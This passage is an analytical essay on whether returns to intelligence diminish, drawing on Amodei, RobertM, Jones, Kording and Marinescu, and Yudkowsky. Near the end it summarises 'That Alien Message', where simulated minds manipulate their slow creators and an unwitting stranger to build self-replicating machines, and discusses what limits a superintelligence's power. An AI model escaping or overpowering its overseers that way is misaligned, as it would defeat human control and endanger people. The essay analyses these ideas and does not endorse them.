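F is the same function as A(x) in the earlier sections, where X was left out of the notation. The total return to raising intelligence from the human level h to a higher level b is F(b, X) − F(h, X). The marginal return is the slope of F at a given level of intelligence, with X held fixed.

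RobertM's definition concerns total returns, whereas Amodei usually talks about marginal returns. Suppose that S is the square root of I. Raising I from 100 to 10,000 then raises S from 10 to 100, making the system ten times as powerful, even though one more unit of intelligence adds only a tenth as much at 10,000 as at 100. Showing that the returns to intelligence diminish therefore doesn't refute the returns claim. One would also have to show that the gains add up to little over the range that people can build, for instance because S approaches a ceiling.

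### Absolute and competitive returns

The return to intelligence in medicine is absolute, meaning that it depends on the disease and not on how clever other people are. In chess the return is competitive, because a player's result also depends on the opponent's strength. In the same interview, Amodei mentioned chess and go as domains with an extremely high ceiling on useful intelligence, and contrasted them with a real world that has "a lot of limiters". But much of the real world is also a contest, including wars, lawsuits, elections, patent races and attacks on computer networks.

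Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.64, which is a modest advantage in one game. In a match of 101 games without draws, however, the stronger player would win the majority more than 99% of the time. If the winner of the match takes the whole prize, the player with this small edge in skill will almost always get all of it. If both players improve by 100 points, their chances against each other stay the same.

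The returns claim covers both kinds of return, because steering includes getting one's way against opponents. But the two can differ in size. A system might win every negotiation and succeed in every cyberattack, yet cure diseases only slightly sooner than people would have. It would give its owner enormous power over other people but add little to what humanity as a whole can do.

### The problem of units

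Elo ratings also show how much the choice of scale matters. If a player starts even with an opponent and improves in three 400-point steps, their expected score rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, 0.99 and 0.999, so each step adds less than the one before. Measured in odds, the same improvement is exponential, since each step multiplies the odds by ten, up to 1,000 to 1. But for a player who starts 1,200 points behind, the same three steps raise the expected score from about 0.001 to 0.01, 0.09 and 0.5, so the returns increase.

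Intelligence has no natural scale, nor an agreed rating system like the one for chess. Suppose a system's steering power is the logarithm of its intelligence, S = log I, so returns diminish sharply. Someone else could call J = log I the system's intelligence, in which case S = J and returns are constant. The two people don't disagree about the world, because the choice of definition doesn't change what any system can do. A claim about whether returns diminish therefore has no content until its author specifies a unit of intelligence.

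Changing the scale for intelligence does not affect the gap in power between two particular systems or a ceiling on the output S. But the ceiling can disappear if S itself is measured on a different scale. In chess, for example, expected score cannot exceed 1, but the same performance expressed as odds has no upper limit. S therefore needs a unit that people care about for its own sake, such as years of healthy life or the probability of reaching a stated goal.

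Computing power is an obvious unit for the input. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes and think the truth could lie anywhere between them. At one, each equal step in ability requires multiplying effective computing power by the same factor, so exponential growth in computing power brings only steady progress. At the other, abilities grow in proportion to computing power, so they would grow exponentially too. Dollars are another possible unit and work in much the same way. Both units measure the resources used to build intelligence, which mixes the returns claim with the practicality claim. A disappointing result per dollar could mean that intelligence is not very useful or that it is expensive to build.

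Returns to intelligence are easier to interpret when measured in time. The measure can be how many years sooner a result arrives, or how many years of work it would have taken human experts. The second measure, expert-years, is suited to comparing groups of different sizes. But it can't measure a result that no number of experts would reach, and such results matter most for a mind that is qualitatively smarter than humans.

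Psychologists measure intelligence in standard deviations among people. An IQ score assigns 15 points to each standard deviation from an average of 100, so it shows a person's rank in the population. On a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 70 billion would have an IQ of 200 or more, and only about 8 billion people are alive, so nobody could calibrate a test at that level. The unit works well for comparing humans, but it stops being usable at about the level where the claim about returns to intelligence begins.

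People who design a scale specially for AI can build in a ceiling without meaning to. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, rates systems on ten qualities such as planning, memory and autonomy. For each quality he picks a lower anchor L and an upper anchor U, and converts a raw result r into

(r − L) / (U − L)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The upper anchor might be the performance of an expert team. Suppose that the anchors are 20 and 80. A system that scores 80 gets a 1, and so does a system that scores 160. Progress beyond the experts would vanish from the chart even if it continued at full speed.

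### Legg and Hutter's average over environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes the most ambitious attempt at a universal scale. It adds up an agent's expected reward V(π, μ) over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, weighting each by 2^(−K(μ)). Legg and Hutter arrived at this score, which section one gave as the background to DeepMind's definitions, by collecting informal definitions of human intelligence from experts and extracting their essential features.

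An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 110-bit program has a weight about 10³⁰ times smaller.

This weighting is one reason the score is a poor guide to power in the real world. A description of the Earth, with its hospitals, supply chains and eight billion inhabitants, would presumably need a very long program, so an agent could go from incompetent to highly capable on Earth alone and its score would hardly change. The natural reply is that agents don't improve on Earth alone. An agent that does well across a huge range of environments must be very good at learning, and it would use the same skill here.

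That reply is reasonable about learning, but learning can't produce rewards that an environment doesn't offer. A clever player does no better than a dull one at fair roulette, but far better at chess. The sum includes both kinds of environment, so you can't tell from a high total whether curing a particular disease is more like roulette or chess. To find out, you need the term V(π, μ) for the actual world, which is more or less what the returns claim is about.

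Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the average to tasks "of current and future human interest", or giving those tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the theorems showing that AIXI, the highest-scoring agent, is the best possible one. It would also require someone to choose the tasks, so the score would depend on that person's judgement about what matters.

Nobody can calculate the full score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) explains that it is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value, but we can never be sure it has reached it. The paper explores approximations that might serve as a practical test for real programs.

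Alex Turner and colleagues instead keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. *Modeling AI Takeoff Scenarios* describes their definition of a state's power as the value an agent can expect from that state, averaged over many possible goals. This is closer to RobertM's "affordances". A woman with money, a passport and an open door can pursue more goals than she could in a locked cell. She is equally intelligent in both places, so the definition measures steering power rather than intelligence.

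### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a unit for how far an agent has steered events towards what it wants. Rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. Then find p, the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent got. Its optimization power is

log₂(1/p) bits

Each extra bit means a target half the size, so hitting a target that covers a millionth of the possibilities takes about 20 bits, and hitting one that covers a trillionth takes about 40.

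To use the formula, one has to know the agent's preferences and have a way to weigh the possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* weighs them using an explicit default distribution, which describes what to expect if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The choice of default can change the answer considerably. If half of all patients recover from an infection without treatment, a doctor whose patient recovers has supplied one bit of optimisation, but if only one in a thousand recovers without treatment, the doctor has supplied about ten bits.

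This suggests a way to express the returns claim, taking as the default whatever the best human organization would achieve with the same equipment and deadline. If such an organization would do as well as the machine one time in a thousand, the machine has supplied about ten bits beyond the human level. Yudkowsky came close to this idea when he remarked that people tend to treat solutions they find obvious as requiring no intelligence, even if a chimpanzee would never find them. They count only the intelligence needed beyond what comes to them without effort.

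Bits don't measure how much an outcome matters. Yudkowsky imagined a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it to the safe position takes one bit, because one of its two positions is good. Putting a shuffled pack of cards into a chosen order takes about 226 bits. The number of bits depends only on a ranking of outcomes, which doesn't record how much better one is than another, so it can't show that the switch matters more than the cards. Yudkowsky noted that someone who knows an agent's full utility function, which does record this, can evaluate the agent's plans by their expected utility instead.

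The first commenter under the post asked how optimization power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that raw bits are not intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". To measure intelligence, he would divide the bits by the resources used and look across many domains. In the production function, bits measure S, and they are evidence about I only when the agents being compared have the same X.

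Dividing by time can also go wrong, because it rewards raw speed. Running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent. Richard Kennaway considered counting bits per second in a comment under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) and pointed out this problem.

Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems. He meant the measure as a standard to think with. It is more useful for finding what a claim about steering leaves unspecified than for deciding whether the claim is true.

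### A simple model of bottlenecks

Units aside, a lot depends on how well intelligence can make up for a shortage of other inputs. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is low, the inputs work like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without more wheels. When σ is high, they work like butter and margarine. A standard function with equal weights on intelligence and the other input is

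S = (½ · Iʳ + ½ · Xʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of I times X. Now keep X at 1 and raise intelligence a hundredfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | I = 1 | I = 10 | I = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in intelligence brings most of the possible gain, and infinite intelligence only doubles output. At an elasticity of 2, the second tenfold increase multiplies output by seven. Amodei and RobertM could apply this formula to the same machine and disagree only about the elasticity.

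Any elasticity below 1 produces a ceiling on output, but the ceiling may be very high. At an elasticity of 0.9, it is 512 times the starting output. Over the range in the table, that row looks much more like the row with no ceiling than like the row that stops at 2. Hardly anyone denies that something other than intelligence will eventually be scarce, so anyone who argues from that scarcity has to show roughly where the ceiling is.

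Every figure in the table also holds only if X stays at 1. The ceiling in the first row is 2X, so an agent that doubles its supply of laboratories, robots or money also doubles the ceiling. Acquiring such resources is part of steering, and a capable agent might be good at it. X is roughly fixed over a week, but over twenty years it may depend on I.

The elasticity has meaning only relative to a unit of intelligence. In the row with σ = 1, output is the square root of I. If intelligence is instead defined as that square root, the same row shows constant returns. Economists avoid this problem by using inputs they can count, such as hours of work or units of computing power, which affects what we can learn about superintelligence from their models.

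### Intelligence saturation

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings Institution working paper, applies this kind of function to a whole economy. Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, wanted to turn the dispute between their fields into a disagreement about measurable parameters. They divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which covers anything a person or machine can do without being physically present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they require.

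Their reasoning comes from robotics and neuroscience. An effector is anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, and once it has removed all the waste, more of it brings nothing. Each sector uses its own capital together with workers, who move to whichever sector pays better. Total output is

Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1 − τ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

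where P is the output of the physical sector, I is now the output of the intelligence sector, τ is the weight on the physical sector, and ρ plays the role that r played above.

Kording and Marinescu's baseline sets the elasticity to 0.6 and τ to 0.2. As intelligence grows without limit and P stays fixed, Y levels off, which they call intelligence saturation. In one simulation, the stock of AI doubles every six months and AI takes over every intelligence task within five years. Wages rise quickly and then flatten. With an elasticity of 1.33 and slower growth in AI, wages fall before automation is complete but can rise forever afterwards. They conclude that anyone who expects unlimited growth from AI must believe that the products of intelligence can readily replace physical ones, or that technology will gradually make this true.

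The model shows how saturation could happen, but not that it is near. If both sectors start with an output of 1, the baseline ceiling is 0.2^(−1.5), or about 11. Almost anyone would consider an economy transformed if it could produce eleven times as much with no additional factories, robots or workers. Kording and Marinescu also try weights from 0.1 to 0.35, which move this ceiling between about 32 and 5. They try elasticities from 0.5 to 0.9 as well, and at 0.9 with the baseline weight, the ceiling is nearly two million.

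Their parameters do not narrow this down much. They acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between the two sectors, so they borrow an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, because capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligent one. They chose τ to illustrate wages that rise and then fall. Both choices are reasonable in a model meant for exploring possibilities, but they are not evidence of how much a superintelligence could do.

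Kording and Marinescu offer evidence that returns have been modest so far. Computers and telecommunications became much cheaper, yet at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s they added no more than one percentage point to annual growth. In an American survey from late 2024, people who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working time, which comes to 1.4% across all workers. These findings are consistent with intelligence saturation, as Kording and Marinescu say, but they are equally consistent with a square-root curve, on which returns diminish but never reach a ceiling. They also come from machines well below the level of intelligence that the returns claim is about.

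In this model, AI capital is the input that grows. Kording and Marinescu interpret it as effective computing power, the product of the amount of hardware, how fully its owners use it, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling the number of systems has the same effect as doubling their efficiency, so the model represents a growing supply of intelligence much better than it represents a smarter mind. A smarter mind could invent methods that need fewer effectors, which would appear as a change in τ or ρ, but the simulations keep both constant while AI improves.

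### Jones on research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, opens with the passage from Amodei's 2024 essay about the marginal returns to intelligence and sets out to quantify them. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, asks how much AI could speed up progress towards a research goal, such as a drug for a particular cancer. He treats research as a range of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can do. The rate of progress is a kind of average of how much gets done on each task, in which slower tasks count for more. A laboratory has a fixed budget, takes wages and prices as given, and divides its money between people and machines to progress as fast as possible.

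Three quantities determine the result: the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at these tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones often sets the bottleneck parameter to −1, which makes the average a harmonic mean and corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Let s be the share of the research budget that goes on machines, and suppose that they all become λ times as productive. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

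1 / [1 − s · (1 − 1/√λ)]²

Jones sets s to 1/3 because, in official statistics, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Machines that are ten times as good then speed up progress by a factor of 1.68, rising to 2.04 for a hundredfold improvement and 2.25 for an infinite one. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, and microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators do the other half, even infinite intelligence speeds up progress by only 44%.

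The ceiling of 2.25 is higher than one might expect from the table above because the laboratory can shift its spending. If it began by spending half on people and half on machines, infinitely good machines would let it spend everything on people. This would double the resources for the human tasks and raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.

Gains are much larger when machines also take over tasks from people. If machines were infinitely capable, automating 25% of the tasks that people now do would make progress up to 4 times as fast. Automating 90% would raise the limit to 225 times, and automating all of them would remove it. Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress at least ten times as fast. Machines can't reach that threshold until they take over about half of the human tasks, however capable they are. To reach it after taking over 60%, they need to be about 100 times as productive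 as today's machines. After taking over 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive.

He applies this to Amodei's country of geniuses. If people still have to do more than half of their present research tasks, millions of cheap geniuses will not speed up research tenfold. Gains might be huge in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but modest in drug development and particle physics. Fields that advance slowly also hold back overall economic growth, just as slow tasks hold back a field.

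Jones's evidence for strong bottlenecks is more direct than that of Kording and Marinescu. In 2019, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the parameter for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field, and about −1 in the typical one. Jones also gives an example from his own work. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything like that much. However, the 2019 estimates come from differences between the people on research teams. Applying them to a machine far more capable than any researcher means extrapolating far beyond the data, and a small change in the parameter greatly changes the ceiling.

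A modest acceleration can also have a large effect over time. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times. Whether that is a large return depends on how long one is prepared to wait, and RobertM's definition sets no time limit.

In Jones's model, machines become better at their tasks, and the output of a task is the productivity of each machine times the number of machines. The laboratory cares only about productivity per dollar, so a machine that is twice as clever has exactly the same effect as one that is half the price. The equations therefore don't distinguish between cheap geniuses and a better mind, which is the distinction Amodei and RobertM disagree about.

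Two of Jones's assumptions make them the same. He assumes that people can do every task, so no part of research requires a superhuman mind. He also assumes that the list of tasks is fixed, so greater intelligence can speed up a task or transfer it to a machine but cannot make it unnecessary. These assumptions are sensible for the AI systems he mainly has in mind. But RobertM expects superintelligence to find ways around obstacles that had seemed fundamental, and the assumptions rule that out.

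Thinking faster and needing fewer experiments can speed up research by very different amounts. A ten-year project might consist of five years of thinking and ten six-month experiments done one after another. A machine that thinks instantly would finish in five years, twice as fast, which is the most that faster thinking alone can achieve. A machine that also learns enough from two experiments to skip the other eight would finish in one year, ten times as fast. Jones's model can represent the first machine. To represent the second, someone would have to estimate how the number of necessary experiments falls as the mind designing them improves.

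## Whether experiments, time and institutions limit the returns

The number of experiments a project needs depends partly on the subject and partly on who designs them. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that even a brilliant designer would need many experiments, and that they would still take time. He expects a country of geniuses to make enormous progress in medicine, but thinks many projects may have a minimum length that extra intelligence can't reduce. If so, a mind far better than the geniuses would finish those projects hardly any sooner.

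### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five things that he guesses limit what intelligence can do. The first is the speed of the outside world. Bacteria and other cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people can take years or decades. Hardware, existing software and other people are slow too. These delays add up because each experiment often depends on the results of the last.

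Intelligence also needs data. Particle physicists have invented many ingenious theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Biologists have more data, but much of it is noisy or ambiguous. Amodei once worked on measuring the proteins in biological samples, and the results didn't show which kinds of cell a protein was in, where in the cell it was, or what stage of life the cell had reached.

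Some systems cannot be predicted far ahead because they are chaotic. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors grow so fast that an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* traces part of the error to atomic-scale uncertainty that no intelligence can remove.

People impose limits as well, through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, all of which work well technically. He assumes that an AI with good values would not break laws or harm people to get round such obstacles. The last limit he describes is physics. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

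The laws of physics are a weak reason to expect the returns to intelligence to run out soon, because limits such as the speed of light don't delay work like developing cancer drugs. In medicine, the argument for limited returns is based mostly on slow experiments and poor data, but a more intelligent researcher could still learn more from each experiment.

Amodei accepts that many of these limits will loosen. Over a decade or so, AI systems might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals. They might also help build the bigger accelerator, reform clinical trials, or create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He therefore expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI systems to find more and more ways around them, though he thinks some limits will never disappear.

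His forecast for biology shows what kind of limit he has in mind. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year. Yet 1,000 years of progress in ten years and 100 years in one year are both a hundred times the normal rate, so the rate can't be what he objects to. He has in mind a fixed delay, plus work that many researchers can do in parallel:

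T = L + W / r

Here W is the amount of progress, measured in years at the ordinary pace, r is how many times faster than usual the parallel work goes, and L is the delay. If L is 4 years and r is 200, then 1,000 years of progress takes 9 years and 100 years takes 4.5. No amount of progress takes less than 4 years, however large r becomes.

Adding more geniuses raises r, but in this picture a mind of higher quality would be worth much more than they are only if it could reduce L. Amodei mentions this possibility in a footnote, saying that AI may choose experiments more cleverly and learn more from a first round, so that a second round can focus on the key questions. He doesn't estimate how much time this would save.

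In the footnote where he predicts that AI will keep getting smarter, he expects AI systems that build better ones to have less effect than one might imagine, because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. He assumes these decreasing returns, so his argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that a much smarter system would find ways round the experiments. On that view, AI systems that build better ones are the most likely route to a smaller L.

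In 2026, Amodei gave Douthat the same reason for his doubts about a "Machine God". He said that some problems in biology require interacting with the world and trying things, and that you have to comply with the laws on new medicines or get them changed. He conceded that it might be possible to go above the genius level. But he found talk of turning "a moon of computation" into an AI god a little sensationalistic and beside the point, even though he expects AI to be the biggest thing ever to happen to humanity.

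### A ten-year drug programme

Imagine a drug programme that takes ten years, of which two go on thinking and eight on trials. If thinking becomes a times as fast and the trials become b times as short, the programme speeds up by a factor of

10 / (2/a + 8/b)

| Years of thinking | Years of trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.25 |
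| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Thinking ten times as fast brings nearly all the benefit of instant thought, and that benefit is small. The large gains come from shorter trials. If better candidates and designs cut the trials to three years, the programme goes 3.3 times as fast. The dispute is therefore about b, how far intelligence can replace the slow steps.

One way to need fewer experiments is to fail less often. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If a company raised its chance of success per drug from 10% to 50%, it would need to try an average of two drugs instead of ten to get one that works. Companies already save some time by testing several drugs at once, so development time would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of trials.

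Another way is to find drugs that work better. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to show whether it is worth having. The statistics of trials support him. Take the doctor from earlier, who said that testing a drug against heart attacks means waiting five years, however intelligent the system that designed it. If half the patients get the drug, the number of heart attacks that a trial must observe is about

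D = 31.4 / (ln h)²

where h is the rate of heart attacks with the drug divided by the rate without it. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance. A drug that prevents a fifth of heart attacks has an h of 0.8, and its trial needs about 630 of them. A drug that prevents four-fifths has an h of 0.2 and needs about 12. The same group of patients will produce 12 heart attacks long before it produces 630, so the doctor's wait depends on how good the drug is. He is still right that nobody can observe what a drug does after five years without waiting five years, and some harms appear only then.

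Scientists can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. Amodei guesses that research on ageing may most need reliable biological signs of how far a person has aged, because waiting for people to die takes decades. But such substitutes can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably believing that irregular beats were dangerous. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Perhaps a far better mind would have foreseen this from what biologists already knew about the heart, but that knowledge may not have been enough without the trial.

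The covid vaccines show that thinking may take up little of the time needed to develop a vaccine. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. By Amodei's count, approval of the mRNA vaccines took nine months, much faster than usual, but he thinks it should have taken about two. If he is right, better institutions would have saved about seven months, while designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. However, the design depended on many years of earlier research, which a better thinker might have shortened considerably.

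Elsewhere he suggests that an effective drug could take about a year from start to finish (the last row of the table). He therefore already assumes that intelligence can replace most of the slow steps, at least for drugs that work very well. To show that a better mind would make a large further difference to such a programme, RobertM would need to argue that it could cut the year to a month or less, or find drugs that the geniuses would miss.

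A long wait for results limits what people can know more than what they can do. Amodei notes in another footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it, since nobody would have lived long enough to prove it. A mind that could reliably predict a drug's effect would not need that proof before going ahead, though the people taking the drug might reasonably want it.

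### Discoveries that came later than they could have

Some famous discoveries came long after the data needed to make them, which suggests that better minds could learn more from existing data. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Albert Einstein explained the drift 56 years later with general relativity, his theory that mass curves space and time. The geometry he used was even older than Le Verrier's report. A sufficiently good physicist might have found the theory in the 1860s without new measurements, though confirming its prediction about the bending of starlight would still have meant waiting for an eclipse.

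Amodei makes a similar point about CRISPR, the gene-editing method that biologists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. He says they had known about this defence since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that about one discovery of this importance happens each year, and that such discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came from small projects that few people thought promising, so a lack of money can't have been the main obstacle. He also thinks most of them don't depend on one another, so a country of geniuses could work on hundreds at once.

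In hindsight, these delays look more avoidable than they were. Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences of CRISPR in the 1980s, but they connected them with viruses only in 2005, after other researchers had sequenced many more viruses. Researchers spent some of the 25 years collecting data, and a better mind would have needed at least some of that data too.

In the comments under his post, RobertM also wrote that scientific institutions had not worked out important details of how very common illnesses spread, and had failed to pass on some of what they did work out. If he is right, current progress is a poor guide to how much could be learned from existing evidence. But his example is at least as strong a case for better-run institutions as for better minds. A country of geniuses who read everything and shared their findings would gain much of this benefit.

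### What a falling apple can reveal

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* makes a much bolder claim about old data. It takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one each second, timed so the pattern is visible only from Earth. The signal stops after about six weeks, having delivered 4,194,304 bits.

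Scientists find that the bits form a grid of 512 columns by 256 rows, which looks like a picture of objects in a space with more dimensions than ours. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and small movements of the same objects fit it well. Physicists work out equations of motion, revise them after the third grid, and by the fifth can predict the picture almost exactly. They learn much of the physics of another universe from a handful of still images because they have a decade to think about each one.

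The senders turn out to be fairly slow-witted beings who are running the human universe as a simulation. The humans persuade the senders to give them access to their version of the internet, read a few of their physics papers, solve their equivalent of the protein-folding problem, and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix some vials that arrive by post. The mixture produces tiny machines that build better machines. By then, three days have passed for the senders since the conversation began, and half a billion years for the humans.

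Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information from his senses. He claims that a perfect reasoner watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, although it might think Newton's theory more likely. He agrees with the common objection that a given amount of data limits how much anyone can deduce, but he says the limit is that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could in theory pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a picture contains millions of bits. The limit therefore need not be anywhere near human performance.

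The computational physicist who writes as titotal worked through the apple example and concluded that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. A superintelligence could learn a great deal from the first few frames, including that there are objects, that they exist in three dimensions, and that the apple falls with constant acceleration. Later frames mostly repeat what earlier ones showed. A 400-megapixel photograph contains an enormous number of bits, but if it was taken with the lens cap on, it shows no more than a photograph from a toy camera.

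Gravity is far harder to identify than acceleration. In Newton's theory masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. That looks more like evidence against the theory than for it to someone who has never heard of the Earth. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In empty space, each would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds, which is too little for any webcam to detect. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as hard. titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation doesn't divide by the apple's mass, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion.

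To measure the gravitational attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance, and an enclosure that kept out moving air. titotal argues more broadly that scientists discover laws by isolating one variable at a time, often with equipment that has to be built for the purpose. An AI with the same information could get through this process far faster than people did, but it would still need the experiments.

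The apple in titotal's example image and the grass in a second image are both computer-generated. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could correctly deduce either law from the pictures. A superintelligence that saw only such images would have to seriously consider that simple animation software produced them.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the reasoner would have general relativity as a hypothesis, which titotal takes to mean that it would give the theory a fairly high probability, though titotal acknowledges that other readings are possible. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible if it means only that the reasoner would consider the theory, because a reasoner with unlimited computing power that considers every simple set of equations will consider Einstein's. But steering the world requires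 knowing which equations are true, and thousands of others would fit three frames of an apple equally well. A LessWrong wiki summary reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes a more modest claim, that a large team could deduce "principles on the order of Galilean gravity" from a frame or two. If the team had a few frames, titotal would largely accept that.

A list of good hypotheses still helps in choosing the next experiment. Someone who had thought of both Newton's theory and Einstein's could look for a measurement where their predictions differ, such as Mercury's orbit or the bending of starlight during an eclipse. Most human experiments are less well chosen. This supports the idea that a better mind would need fewer experiments, but not that it would need none.

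The story's ending provides less support than its beginning. Half a billion years in three days is about 60 billion times human speed, while Amodei expects AI systems to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. The humans also use results from the senders' own laboratories. The humans' machines then work on the first attempt, based on calculation alone, which is what someone who believes in bottlenecks would dispute.

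### From known laws to a working drug

A real AI system can read about gravity in a textbook, so it would not have to deduce it from an apple. One commenter under RobertM's post asked what an experiment is for, in principle, if the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. Experiments are needed to find the laws. After that, the commenter suggested, they mainly save computation, and a good enough reasoner could get things right on the first attempt much more often than people do.

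Others replied that the laws of physics describe how things change but not what is there to begin with. Knowing physics is not enough to work out what a dog is, or which proteins a particular tumour makes. The commenter agreed that a superintelligence would need some data about biology, but thought the amount people use was a poor guide to how much it would need.

Experiments can also save an enormous amount of computation. A chemist with a test tube can find out in an afternoon how caffeine behaves. Quantum mechanics gives the equation that governs the electrons in a molecule, and the obvious way to solve it is to divide space into a grid and store a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. With ten grid points in each direction, n electrons require 10³ⁿ numbers. A water molecule has 10 electrons and needs 10³⁰ numbers. Caffeine, a small molecule for a drug, has 102 electrons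 and needs 10³⁰⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists can avoid the obvious method by using approximations, which work well for many molecules and badly for others, and they often find out which by experiment. A superintelligence would presumably invent better approximations. The grid calculation shows that knowing the laws doesn't remove the need for experiments, but it doesn't show how many experiments a clever reasoner could skip.

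AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best existing example of AI skipping experiments. Determining one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, and AlphaFold predicts many shapes accurately in minutes or hours. Amodei cites it as a proof of principle because decades of careful physical modelling had done much worse. But its developers trained it on more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had already determined, so the time it saves depends on half a century of laboratory work.

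Protein folding was an unusually favourable case because it had one well-defined question and a large, clean set of known answers. No comparable data exist for predicting whether a drug will cause liver damage in a few patients out of 10,000. Better reasoning can probably replace many of the experiments in problems like protein folding, but fewer in problems like liver damage unless somebody finds a cheap way to collect the missing data. A country of geniuses could also avoid many of these experiments, and nobody has yet measured how many more a better mind would avoid.

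### Limits that depend on consent

Amodei told Douthat that an AI that "didn't have to care about us humans" could perhaps go to Mars, build automated factories and create its own society. But he said that people are trying to build systems that fit into human society and improve it, and that there is a maximum rate at which this can happen humanely. So at least some of the slowness he expects comes from how a well-behaved system would treat people.

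The returns claim is about what a system could do, so it matters why an AI waits for a regulator's approval. If it waits because it respects the law, it could choose not to, and the wait doesn't reduce its affordances. Its affordances are smaller if it has to wait because people control the factory and won't let it start. Amodei's essay groups both situations under "constraints from humans", which is reasonable in an essay about what AI could achieve if everything goes well, but anyone estimating how much power a superintelligence would have needs to separate them.

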